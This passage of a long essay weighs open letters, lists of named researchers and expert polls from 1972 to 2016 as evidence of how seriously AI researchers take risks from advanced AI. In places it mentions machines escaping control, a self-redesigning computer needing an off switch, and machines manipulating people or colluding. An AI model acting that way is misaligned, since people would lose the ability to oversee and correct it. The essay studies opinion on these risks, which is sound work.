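The sharp letter attracts fewer than a third as many signatures as the mild one, but each is much better evidence, because the ratio between the two signing rates is 10 for the sharp letter and 1.5 for the mild one. Readers who disagree with the guesses of 60 and 40 percent can substitute their own. With 80 and 20 percent, for example, the answer is 50 percent. But George, LeCun and Etzioni all signed without being afraid, which suggests that the mild letter was easy for such people to sign.

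Collecting more signatures does not help much in estimating how many researchers are fearful. In the example, tripling the fearful share from 20 to 60 percent raises the share of all researchers who sign the mild letter only from 44 to 52 percent. For the real letter, the share who signed is unknown because nobody counted the researchers who saw it and decided not to sign.

### Later letters with sharper wording

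Over the next eleven years, people signed several statements that were harder to agree with casually. The first came from the same institute in July 2015, when more than 1,000 scientists and researchers called for an international ban on autonomous weapons. WGBH (2015) found its tone more forceful than the January letter's. But it concerned weapons that people would deliberately build and use, so it is not evidence of expert opinion about machines that escape control.

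In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter lists 31,810 signatures. People who build AI would be less willing to sign it than a request for research, since it asks them to pause some of their work. Still, someone could want a pause because of lost jobs or false news without ever thinking about extinction.

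The statement closest to the sharp one in the example appeared on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a single sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority" and puts the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio signed, but LeCun did not. In 2024 he told an interviewer that the idea of AI becoming a threat to humanity was "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot.

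A signer of this sentence accepts the third and fourth claims, that there is some risk of extinction and that reducing it deserves priority. The sentence is far better evidence than the 2015 letter and, unlike that letter, it separated LeCun from Hinton and Bengio, but it gives no probability. The 5 percent figure for unafraid signers is also probably too low for company heads, who may want to look responsible or to influence government rules. If 25 percent of unafraid executives would sign, an executive's signature would raise the reader's estimate only from 20 to 33 percent. Hinton's signature is stronger evidence, because he had just given up a senior job at Google to say the same thing.

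Researchers who are less worried about AI risk can collect signatures too. In July, Fortune (2023) reported that a group of AI experts had jointly played down the "nightmare scenario" and saw an opportunity for Britain to lead in professional and technical standards.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. (The institute's website wrongly dates it to 22 September.) It has 134,015 signatures, over ten times as many as the 2015 letter, and most of the signers cannot be AI researchers. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. The three chief executives who had signed the extinction statement were not among the first signers. Calling extinction risk a global priority required little of them, but a ban would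 have stopped their companies from building what they were trying to build.

In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier," more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Naam had complained that Hawking, Musk and Gates did not work in AI, but that complaint does not apply to these signers. They were also asking for something that might slow down their own employers, which makes insincerity less likely. But they asked for the ability to slow down, which an employee could want even while thinking a disaster quite unlikely. The letter is therefore better evidence of worry about speed than of any particular belief about extinction.

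## Lists of AI researchers who had voiced concern

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Naam with his own list in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex on 22 May 2015. He relied mainly on what researchers had said or written themselves. He knew that a signature on the 2015 letter proved little. When a reader pointed out that LeCun had signed it, he replied that pretty much every skeptic who had dismissed AI risk had signed it too.

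Alexander began by recalling that, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone believed in AI risk besides "random Internet crackpots". Then Gates, Hawking and Musk said they were worried, along with hundreds of academics and investors. The objection then became that a few academics and businesspeople might believe it, but "never real experts in the field". He cited the articles in Popular Science, Fusion and Marginal Revolution, and accused Naam of quoting the same "cherry-picked" researchers as everyone else.

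This is a fair account of the press, but not of every critic. Karnofsky, for example, had been looking for endorsers with relevant expertise since 2007, years before the celebrities voiced concern.

### Who got onto the list

Alexander limited his list to the most prestigious researchers, meaning full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers or respected scientists at big companies. They had to work in AI and machine learning and to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". He wrote that some had written books on the subject, while others had only said it was important and deserved study.

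The main problem is the "and/or", which lets a researcher who expects superhuman machines soon and welcomes them qualify as easily as one who fears them. Readers quickly suggested two people who showed the problem. The statistician Larry Wasserman expected human-level AI fairly soon and thought it could become superintelligent within days, but he put the risk of human extinction below 1 percent. Alexander wrote that he was not sure he could count Wasserman "on our side or any side". Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI research, thought human-level AI likely by 2050 but put the risk of extinction this century below 0.01 percent.

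Slate Star Codex listed ten living researchers, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The table sorts the blog's evidence for each of them by the four claims that "concern" can cover. "Partly" marks a hedged or passing remark.

| Researcher | Research is worth doing | Human-level AI will probably come | Real chance of catastrophe | Work deserves priority now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | yes | yes | yes | yes |
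| Steve Omohundro, Self-Aware Systems | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| David McAllester, Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Murray Shanahan, Imperial College London | partly | partly | yes | no |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, University of Lugano | partly | yes | partly | no |
| Richard Sutton, University of Alberta | partly | yes | partly | no |
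| Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | no | partly | partly | no |
| Andrew Davison, Imperial College London | partly | partly | no | no |
| Hans Moravec, formerly Carnegie Mellon | no | yes | welcomes replacement | no |
| Alan Turing (died 1954) | no | partly | partly | no |
| I. J. Good (died 2009) | no | yes | no | no |

All ten living researchers at least took human-level AI seriously, but only five plainly described a grave danger, and only Russell and Omohundro plainly wanted the work to start soon. So the list is much better evidence about the arrival of human-level AI than about catastrophe, which Naam had asked about.

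Even the stronger entries need careful reading. Alexander's evidence for Shanahan was Amazon's description of a forthcoming book. McAllester called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario", but he also expected the early stages of AGI to be safe and to give researchers a test bed for later, more dangerous stages. One commenter thought he should come off the list because he seemed to believe people could build AGI first and work out how to make it friendly afterwards.

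Alexander reported that McAllester had chaired the AAAI panel's group on long-term control, yet the panel's skeptical report contained no sign that one of its leading members saw such a danger. AAAI's list of panelists also includes Etzioni, who was on Naam's opposing list.

Davison wrote that superhuman AI might arrive in perhaps 20 to 30 years and that everyone should be talking about it. He called himself "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp" but otherwise declined to say whether the results would be good or bad. Hutter thought this century might see a technological explosion, and his most pessimistic remark was that the value of an individual life would drop in a world of simulated minds. Schmidhuber said Russell's concerns seemed reasonable. He suggested a machine that changes its own code only when it can prove the change serves its original goals, but admitted that other people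 would build such machines with different goals and that the machines would compete.

Moravec is the worst fit for a list of concerned researchers. He predicted that machines would match people by 2040 and surpass them by 2050, and he embraced them as humanity's evolutionary heirs. According to *History of AI Risk Thought*, a summary of Muehlhauser's historical research, he accepted that AI might be an existential risk but thought society should probably face it to solve other threats. Sutton's entry leaves out that, in the same Puerto Rico talk, he attacked the effort to control such machines.

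Alexander's post quoted Good's most famous sentence, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but left out its condition, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it. When a commenter challenged him, Alexander supplied the condition and quoted another line of Good's, that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good saw a problem of control but still wanted the machine built soon. The commenter also objected that Good was writing in 1965, before computer scientists understood how hard it is to search enormous spaces of possible solutions. Turing's and Good's writings show that the idea is nearly as old as the computer, but they aren't evidence of what AI researchers believed in 2015.

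The same commenter suspected that most of the experts accepted only the mild claim that very capable software might be hard to control, and did not share MIRI's more dramatic views. Alexander answered that Omohundro cited Yudkowsky, that Russell served on MIRI's advisory board, and that Legg's dissertation had praised the Singularity Institute as the "premier organization" for safe AI. This is a good reply about these three people, but it also means that three of the five who described a grave danger had ties to one small organisation or admired it, so their opinions were not fully independent.

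### Did skeptics and believers agree?

Alexander did not think the field was split into two camps, and he feared that his list would make it look that way. He wrote that the skeptics kept saying that AI was nowhere near human level, with no obvious path there, and that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both points, and said that the leaders of the AI-risk movement did too. He noted that Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the researchers in Bostrom's own poll did. As he saw it, both sides wanted a couple of bright people to start preliminary work without anyone panicking.

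He first cited LeCun, whom he called probably the most vocal skeptic. LeCun had told an interviewer that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people needed to think about it, design precautions and set guidelines. LeCun compared this with the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which began before genetic engineering was in wide use, and added that "we have quite a bit of time".

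The second was Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel. Headlines presented him as saying there was nothing to fear. In a longer interview with National Public Radio, he doubted that a virtual receptionist of the kind his team was building could take over the world. According to the reporter, he compared this to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity, and he and other scientists had been asking how to design an emergency off switch for a computer that can redesign itself. He thought the stakes were high enough that even a small chance of such scenarios justified "investing time and effort to be proactive".

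Horvitz favoured some research, which Alexander called pretty much the position of many of the most zealous believers. But Horvitz's reason was that the stakes were high even though the probability of a catastrophe was small. Tallinn also favoured some research, and he had put the chance of death from an AGI disaster in double digits. A donor would therefore learn little about how likely a catastrophe was from their agreement on research.

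Alexander conceded "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act". He thought these depended mostly on whether there would be a "hard takeoff", the sudden leap past human level that Bostrom took seriously. Engineers can fix each fault as it appears if machines improve over decades, but they need the solution beforehand if the improvement takes days. He also saw less evidence than he would have liked that most AI researchers with opinions understood the possibility of a hard takeoff or the technical work on the problem.

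This concession matters more than he suggested. LeCun's "quite a bit of time" is safe advice only if there is no sudden takeoff, so people who disagree about when to start also disagree about how dangerous the machines will be. Researchers who have not understood an argument can't be said to agree with the people making it, even if both groups would fund the same two or three postdocs.

Later evidence supports the convergence thesis much more on the value of research than on its priority. When Grace's project AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers, two thirds called the problem Russell describes at least moderately important, but only a third thought working on it was at least as valuable as working on other problems in the field. The agreement against bans did not last either. Russell, the first name on Alexander's list, signed the 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

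### What a list cannot count

Alexander stated who qualified for his list but not how many researchers of that rank there were, so the list doesn't show what share of them were worried. Suppose there were 1,000 researchers as eminent as the people on it. If 1 percent were worried, a diligent compiler could find ten names. If 30 percent were worried, there would be 300 names to find, and a compiler who stopped at ten would publish a list of the same length.

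Grace objected that collections of quotations in general could mislead outsiders in either direction, because they include only what gets published. Russell, whom Alexander quoted, said that senior people who had never publicly shown concern were "privately thinking" that the field should take the issue very seriously. Researchers who found the subject silly also had little reason to say anything.

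Alexander knew that a list of concerned researchers is more informative when readers know what share of the field it represents. When a commenter asked why he did not worry about global warming instead, he joked that he would list the concerned climatologists, but he would have to write down 97 percent of them.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in AI, gave one of the few estimates of the share of researchers who were worried. He estimated that about 5 of the roughly 70 students at his institution, or 7 percent, cared about risks from AI in some form, and called this "certainly a minority position". This is one person's guess about one institution, and he said he might have missed some. But it is better evidence of how common the worry was than the ten names are.

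Opposing lists are easy to make, and their lengths mean little. Naam had quoted four researchers and Alexander ten living ones, but Alexander was trying to be thorough and had help from people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. The two groups also weren't equally well known. A doctoral student in the field wrote that most people could describe in detail what Ng and LeCun were known for, and that Hutter's and Legg's theoretical work was closer to philosophy than science. Another reader answered that Legg's company, DeepMind, had a strong record of concrete progress. Steinhardt thought the list would be more convincing if Alexander kept only people about as famous as Ng and LeCun. A third commenter said it was unfair to call those two cherry-picked, since they were the most prominent people in the most promising branch of AI. The commenter was right about their standing, but their views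 could still have been unusual among researchers.

Another objection is that a field may attract people who already hold the belief in question. A commenter called Harald K compared AI researchers with astrophysicists. He thought an unreasonable number of astrophysicists believed in past or present microbes on Mars. People who are optimistic about finding life there are more likely to become astrophysicists, so their optimism is weak evidence. Alexander replied that he did not mind this argument unless the people making it also dismissed outsiders as ignorant, in which case "you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone".

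The reply works against someone who changes arguments to suit the witness. It doesn't answer Harald K, since, as another commenter pointed out, insiders and outsiders can both be unreliable for different reasons. But the selection Harald K described would mainly inflate the share of researchers who expect human-level machines, because people who expect AI to succeed are more likely to study it. People who expect it to kill everyone have a reason to avoid the field, or to join MIRI. Harald K's objection therefore weakens Davison's entry, for instance, much more than Russell's or McAllester's.

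A commenter who worked in AI said the list read a little like a list of biologists who reject evolution, though he admitted the worried researchers were less marginal. A list of names can establish little by itself, since creationists have also compiled long ones.

Such a list can still refute a universal claim. Russell's entry alone disproves Sofge's statement that genuine AI researchers were not worried. When a commenter complained that Alexander was appealing to authority, another pointed out that the names are weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but direct evidence that some real experts take the danger seriously.

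### Copies and later lists

Two days after Alexander's post, Krakovna republished parts of it on the Future of Life Institute's website. She called it a "comprehensive review" of prominent researchers' opinions, although Alexander had deliberately picked people on one side. She quoted his criteria and his passage on agreement, left out the paragraph on urgency and sudden takeoff, and concluded that AI researchers agree "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". Her shorter version would have made the field look more united than Alexander's post did.

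Naam's list also spread when a site called The Libertarian Republic republished it. Polhemus (2015) announced this in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, a post on the blog of Littman's department at Brown.

Alexander left a note to investigate two more candidates, Edward Fredkin and Marvin Minsky. Minsky, a founder of AI research, had worried in 1984 that people might struggle to make machines do what they want because they can't express their true desires. Muehlhauser had already collected older material in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, but that timeline follows ideas rather than experts and includes fiction, such as Jack Williamson's 1947 story about robots that protect people so zealously that they lobotomise anyone who resists. Yampolskiy produced a survey of skeptics in 2021, though he believes in AI risk himself and ended by suggesting ways to reduce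 skepticism among AI researchers.

In 2016 Etzioni went from quoting researchers to polling them, to show that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. In a reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, his critics objected that he was answering Bostrom's surveys with one of his own and ignoring the argument that had made Bostrom's book influential.

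## The first expert polls and the fight over them

Unlike a list of worried researchers, a poll can include those who are not worried, if they respond. Etzioni's 2016 poll was at least the seventh since 1972 in which people in or near AI estimated when machines would match or surpass human intelligence. In at least four of the seven, respondents also judged how dangerous such machines would be.

### Michie's poll of 1972

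Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, described the earliest of these polls in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field took part. Some of them answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

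So forty years before Karnofsky's post, about half of the specialists who answered thought the risk was more than negligible. But Michie reported the result in a single sentence and gave neither the exact question nor the number of replies. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. "Takeover" may also have meant something milder than extinction. Elsewhere in the article, Michie described a danger that city dwellers would come to depend on computer networks that nobody could fully understand or control. Most respondents expected success in AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

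Michie's remark about cities came out of a meeting in June 1972, when ten men from the field and related industries gathered on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from intelligent machines. They decided it was "too early" to speculate. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of the meeting, argues that this was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding. If that is right, researchers in 1972 had a reason to put the subject off whether or not they had strong counterarguments.

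### The conference polls of 2006 to 2011

Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, collected the earlier results while preparing their own larger poll. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes some answers from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, whose guests included every living participant in the 1956 meeting that founded the field. Of 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never".

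(Müller and Bostrom also reprinted Michie's answers about dates, probably with a slip. They gave the figures as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 respondents. They are therefore probably numbers of people, and the median answer was 50 years, or 2022.)

The next two polls surveyed people with a special interest in general AI, and almost none of them answered "never." *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a March 2009 poll of 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be taken for a person. AI Impacts, in *AGI-09 Survey*, warns that people at such a conference were probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing.

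Goertzel and colleagues also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first such machine came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. The answers "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 respondents put the chance above 60 percent whoever built it. Müller and Bostrom point out that the poll was not anonymous, which may have made people more careful in their answers.

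*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) is based on 35 forms collected in January 2011 at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a response rate of about 41 percent. The median respondent gave human-level machines a 50 percent chance by 2050, and only two of the 35 thought them impossible. Many respondents assigned substantial probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, so the split reflected individual uncertainty as much as disagreement between respondents. Only eight respondents worked in AI or robotics. Sandberg and Bostrom described the survey as an informal poll of "an already self-selected group" and gave its results little weight.

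### Whom Müller and Bostrom asked

Müller and Bostrom wanted a broader sample. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent one online questionnaire to four groups.

- They wrote to 88 people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in 2011. Most were theorists, many of them critical of claims that AI would progress easily.
- They wrote to 111 people who had attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one on its risks. Müller and Bostrom hosted the first and organised the second.
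- They wrote to the mailing list of the Greek association for AI, which has about 250 members, all published researchers.
- They wrote to the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's index of academic papers.

In total, Müller and Bostrom counted 549 invitations and 170 answers, a response rate of 31 percent. They sent only one form to anyone who belonged to two groups but counted the answer in both, so slightly fewer than 170 people may have replied.

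They coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for AI that matches a typical person in most professions. They avoided terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "singularity", which might have linked the questionnaire with a particular camp. After an opening question about which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, they asked by what year respondents would put the chance of HLMI at 10, 50 and 90 percent, assuming that nothing badly disrupted science. Then they asked how likely it was that, once HLMI existed, machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years and within thirty. Last, again assuming HLMI existed, respondents divided 100 percentage points among five long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

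The years in the table are medians, and the outcome figures are average percentages.

| Group | Answers | HLMI 10%, 50%, 90% likely by | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy conference | 43 of 88 | 2023, 2048, 2080 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022, 2040, 2065 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
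| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 2020, 2050, 2093 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| 100 most cited | 29 of 100 | 2024, 2050, 2070 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022, 2040, 2075 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Alexander thought the urgency depended on a sudden takeoff, which few respondents expected. The median estimate of the chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of HLMI was 10 percent overall and 5 percent among the most-cited authors. For within thirty years, the medians were 75 and 50 percent.

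Müller and Bostrom reported that experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result at about one in three, and thought this was reason enough to start research before it was too late.

### Where the one in three comes from

The one in three is the sum of the last two columns for everybody, 13 + 18 = 31 percent. But 115 of the 170 answers, or 68 percent, came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Those people gave the two bad outcomes about 36 percent on average. The other 55 answers, from the Greek association and the most-cited authors, averaged about 20 percent. So

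0.68 × 36 + 0.32 × 20 ≈ 31.

The total depends on how many people from each group replied, and it would fall toward 20 percent in a poll of technical researchers alone. The overall figure for "extremely bad", the outcome closest to what people mean by AI risk, is 18 percent, compared with 8 percent for the most-cited authors and 6 percent for the Greek researchers.

Scott Alexander later wrote on Slate Star Codex that the poll had oversampled "weird futurist conferences". That is a fair description of the AGI conferences, whose guests were committed to building general AI, but it does not explain the answers from the philosophers in Thessaloniki. They expected HLMI eight years later than the AGI group and were often skeptical of the whole project, yet they considered the bad outcomes almost as likely. They may have thought about the question more than busy engineers have.

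The 8 percent is the best single number in the poll, and at least one person who had an interest in a higher number used it. Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, quoted only the most-cited authors' figures in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He wrote that AI scientists were divided about the effects of HLMI and gave "just 8%" as their average for existential catastrophe. He also doubted that people who build practical AI systems are good at long-range forecasting.

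### The people who did not answer

The 8 percent comes from 29 people, and 71 of the most-cited authors ignored the questionnaire. If *x* is the average percentage that those 71 would have given to existential catastrophe, the average for all 100 is

(29 × 8 + 71 × *x*) / 100 ≈ 2.3 + 0.71*x*.

If all 71 people who did not reply would have said zero, the average would be about 2 percent. If they would have said 4, it would be about 5 percent, and if they resembled the people who replied, it would be 8. It could also be higher, since some of them may have been worried but too busy to reply. Even an average of 2 percent would not show a consensus that the danger is imaginary, although in that case 71 people would have seen no danger.

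There is reason to think that skeptics were less likely to reply. The invitation said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so a researcher who found the subject silly could tell what the answers were for. In the same letter, Müller and Bostrom wrote that the poll would reflect researchers' actual views only if "nearly everybody" answered, and they urged people to reply especially if they thought the exercise misguided. Fewer than a third replied, so the poll did not meet their condition.

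Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had attacked the ambitions of AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), was a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference but refused to take part in the poll. He told Müller and Bostrom that he would not think of answering "such a biased questionnaire" and that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. They printed his reply as characteristic. He would presumably have ticked "never", but the averages don't include him.

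To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the Thessaloniki group and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median, and the one from the Thessaloniki group expected it later than that group's. Müller and Bostrom found "no support" for the worry that non-respondents expected a later arrival, but acknowledged that three people were too few for confidence.

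The check is weaker than that admission suggests. Müller and Bostrom reported only how the three answered the question about dates, so readers can't use the check to assess the 8 percent. And 25 of the 28 declined a second time, so the people who most disliked the questionnaire were still missing. Alexander conceded the general problem in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, writing that the least speculative people might have thought the whole issue stupid and not returned the form.

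Some skeptics did reply. The respondents' comments in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* include one that ends "Boring questionnaire" and another from someone who thought AI would make no progress until the field took Dreyfus's objections into account.

### What the respondents had in mind

The comments also help explain what respondents meant by "bad". Bill Hibbard thought the main problem was that AI would let a small group dominate everyone else, not that it would wipe humanity out. Others worried about who would own the machines and what people would do without work. A respondent with any of these fears could have put many points on "on balance bad" without expecting machines to escape control. The 31 percent therefore mixes the third claim, that AI carries a real chance of catastrophe, with ordinary worries about politics and jobs.

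Several people whose views are central to this history left signed comments a year or more before journalists began asking. Russell wrote that managing AI would be harder than managing engineered organisms and that it was time for his field "to grow up". Selman called recent progress "both exciting and somewhat concerning". The roboticist Wolfram Burgard had "no fears in this regard", and Stephen Muggleton, a machine-learning researcher, blamed the fear on the sales of books and films.

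Dietterich argued that machines might integrate all the world's information to inform human decisions, but he saw no incentive for anyone to let them act widely on their own. This is close to the objection about tools and agents that Karnofsky had guessed experts held but had not voiced. Dietterich was predicting the market, and the prediction now looks wrong, since AI companies sell agents that act on their users' behalf. He named one "chief danger", that such machines might affect the world by manipulating people, but he doubted it would happen because several machines with different owners would have to collude.

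Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, complained that the last two questions forced people who did not believe in HLMI to assume it would exist. He was right that this makes the answers harder to interpret. Someone who thinks HLMI almost impossible might still write 20 percent beside "existential catastrophe", and that estimate would apply only if HLMI existed.

Later polling suggests that selection affected the dates too. In early 2017 the AI researcher Toby Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to 200 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and to readers of a news website. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh 2017) reported a median date for even odds of 2061 among the conference authors and 2039 among the readers. Müller and Bostrom's headline date of 2040, the median of their full sample, was therefore closer to the guess of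 interested members of the public. The most-cited authors' 2050 was closer to Walsh's experts than 2040 was. The most-cited authors' answers on outcomes also resembled those in a much larger 2016 survey of conference authors, which is some evidence that the 8 percent was not a fluke of having only 29 replies.

### Etzioni asks the Fellows

Etzioni, who had signed the 2015 letter although he thought the existential risk overblown, objected to Müller and Bostrom's poll because journalists influenced by Bostrom's book were writing frightening stories. He complained in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* that Bostrom had given neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions and had relied on data from Greece. Müller and Bostrom's paper contains both the rates and the wording. The complaint about Greece is partly fair, since 69 of the 170 answers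 came from the Thessaloniki conference or the Greek association. But Etzioni did not mention that the poll also covered the 100 most-cited authors, the group most like the one he later polled.

In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on behalf of Oren Etzioni to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to AI. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows (41 percent) replied.

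| When superintelligence will arrive | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni's survey was a better sample of eminent researchers than Müller and Bostrom's because it drew nearly three times as many replies as they got from the most-cited authors, and had a higher response rate. Forty-four Fellows gave their names, including Hinton, Brooks and Norvig. Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that for 92.5 percent of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He granted that surveys have limited scientific value and that the risk of superintelligence was among the valid concerns about AI, but he thought the data did not support predictions that it was in sight.

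That is a modest conclusion about dates, but the headline makes a bold claim about danger, and nobody had asked the Fellows whether superintelligence was a threat to humanity. The magazine may have changed the headline later, because AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* cites the same article under a milder title, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think." That title also makes a claim about danger that the poll didn't test.

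### Dafoe and Russell reply

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review. Russell had been one of Etzioni's 80 respondents and had ticked "more than 25 years", which put him among the experts who supposedly saw no threat. He and Dafoe wrote that, by the same reasoning, Bostrom did not believe in the threat either, because Bostrom thought the dates in his own poll were too early. They asked whether people should also ignore climate change if its worst effects were more than 25 years off.

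They argued that the two polls agreed, and the numbers support them. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave even odds of HLMI by 2050, and even odds of superintelligence within thirty years after that. Someone with those views answering Etzioni's poll in 2016 would have had to choose "more than 25 years" from its four options, since that meant after 2041. Walsh also found the two sets of answers similar if "when will we achieve it" in Etzioni's question means the year by which HLMI is 90 percent likely, though he thought the question too ambiguous and the options too coarse for firm conclusions.

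Two of Dafoe and Russell's own claims need qualifying. They remarked that the headline could as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That figure is the sum of Etzioni's middle rows, but it includes a Fellow who commented "Centuries most likely". They also wrote that Bostrom had asked people who should really know, and that more than half of the most-cited respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad effect. Müller and Bostrom had asked 100 people in that group and 29 replied, so more than half may be as few as 15 people. "Bad" also covered mass unemployment as well as extinction.

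Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was short and friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said all three of them agreed that AI risk should be judged by data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. The main objection was that he had asked about dates and drawn a conclusion about danger. He replied only that they differed on "many of the details" and that time would tell.

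### What the two polls support together

The polls support each other on dates. Most of the senior researchers who answered expected machines to reach human level or beyond, and very few expected superintelligence within 25 years. This supports the second claim, that people will probably build human-level AI, but not the claim that experts thought superintelligence was close.

Only Müller and Bostrom's poll covers danger, and it has just 29 answers from the most-cited authors. Their 8 percent estimate assumes that HLMI exists, but a quarter of the Fellows in Etzioni's poll said that superintelligence never would. If the same proportion of the most-cited authors were disbelievers, their estimate without that assumption would be nearer 0.75 × 8 = 6 percent. This calculation mixes two groups and two definitions, so it gives only a rough estimate. Six percent is much lower than Tallinn's "double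 digits" but much higher than anyone would give for a danger they thought their field had refuted.

Both slogans that came out of these polls are therefore wrong about the leading researchers who replied. Those researchers did not put the chance of a bad outcome at one in three, and their answers do not show that they saw no threat. Müller and Bostrom, and then Etzioni, sent a total of 293 invitations to most-cited authors and AAAI Fellows, and 184 (63 percent) went unanswered.

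## Surveys of machine-learning conference authors since 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016, sent to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21 percent) responded. Unlike Etzioni's survey, it asked about danger, and unlike Müller and Bostrom's, it did not rely heavily on guests at the surveyors' own conferences. Katja Grace has repeated the survey three times since with mostly the same questions, so the series also shows how opinion has changed.

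### Why invite every author

Pollsters who write to every author at a conference don't choose their respondents. People get onto the list of authors by having a paper accepted, whatever they think about the future. The pollsters also know who didn't reply and can check whether those people differ from the ones who did.

A self-selected group's views can differ greatly from the field's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a Harvard audience a question adapted from Grace's 2023 survey, about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in the earlier survey. The wording differed a little and two years had passed, but people who come to hear about extinction are unlikely to be typical.

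Not everyone invited to the 2016 survey answered it. Grace's team kept it to about 12 minutes, paid people to complete it, and left its content and goals out of the invitation. They then compared public information on respondents with that on 399 authors who hadn't replied, and called the differences small. The regional differences were small, but non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, against 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents, so established researchers were somewhat less likely to answer.

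The design also gives every author the same weight, so a first-year student's answer counts as much as Hinton's. This is suitable for measuring opinion across the field, but not for learning the views of its leaders.

### What researchers said in 2016

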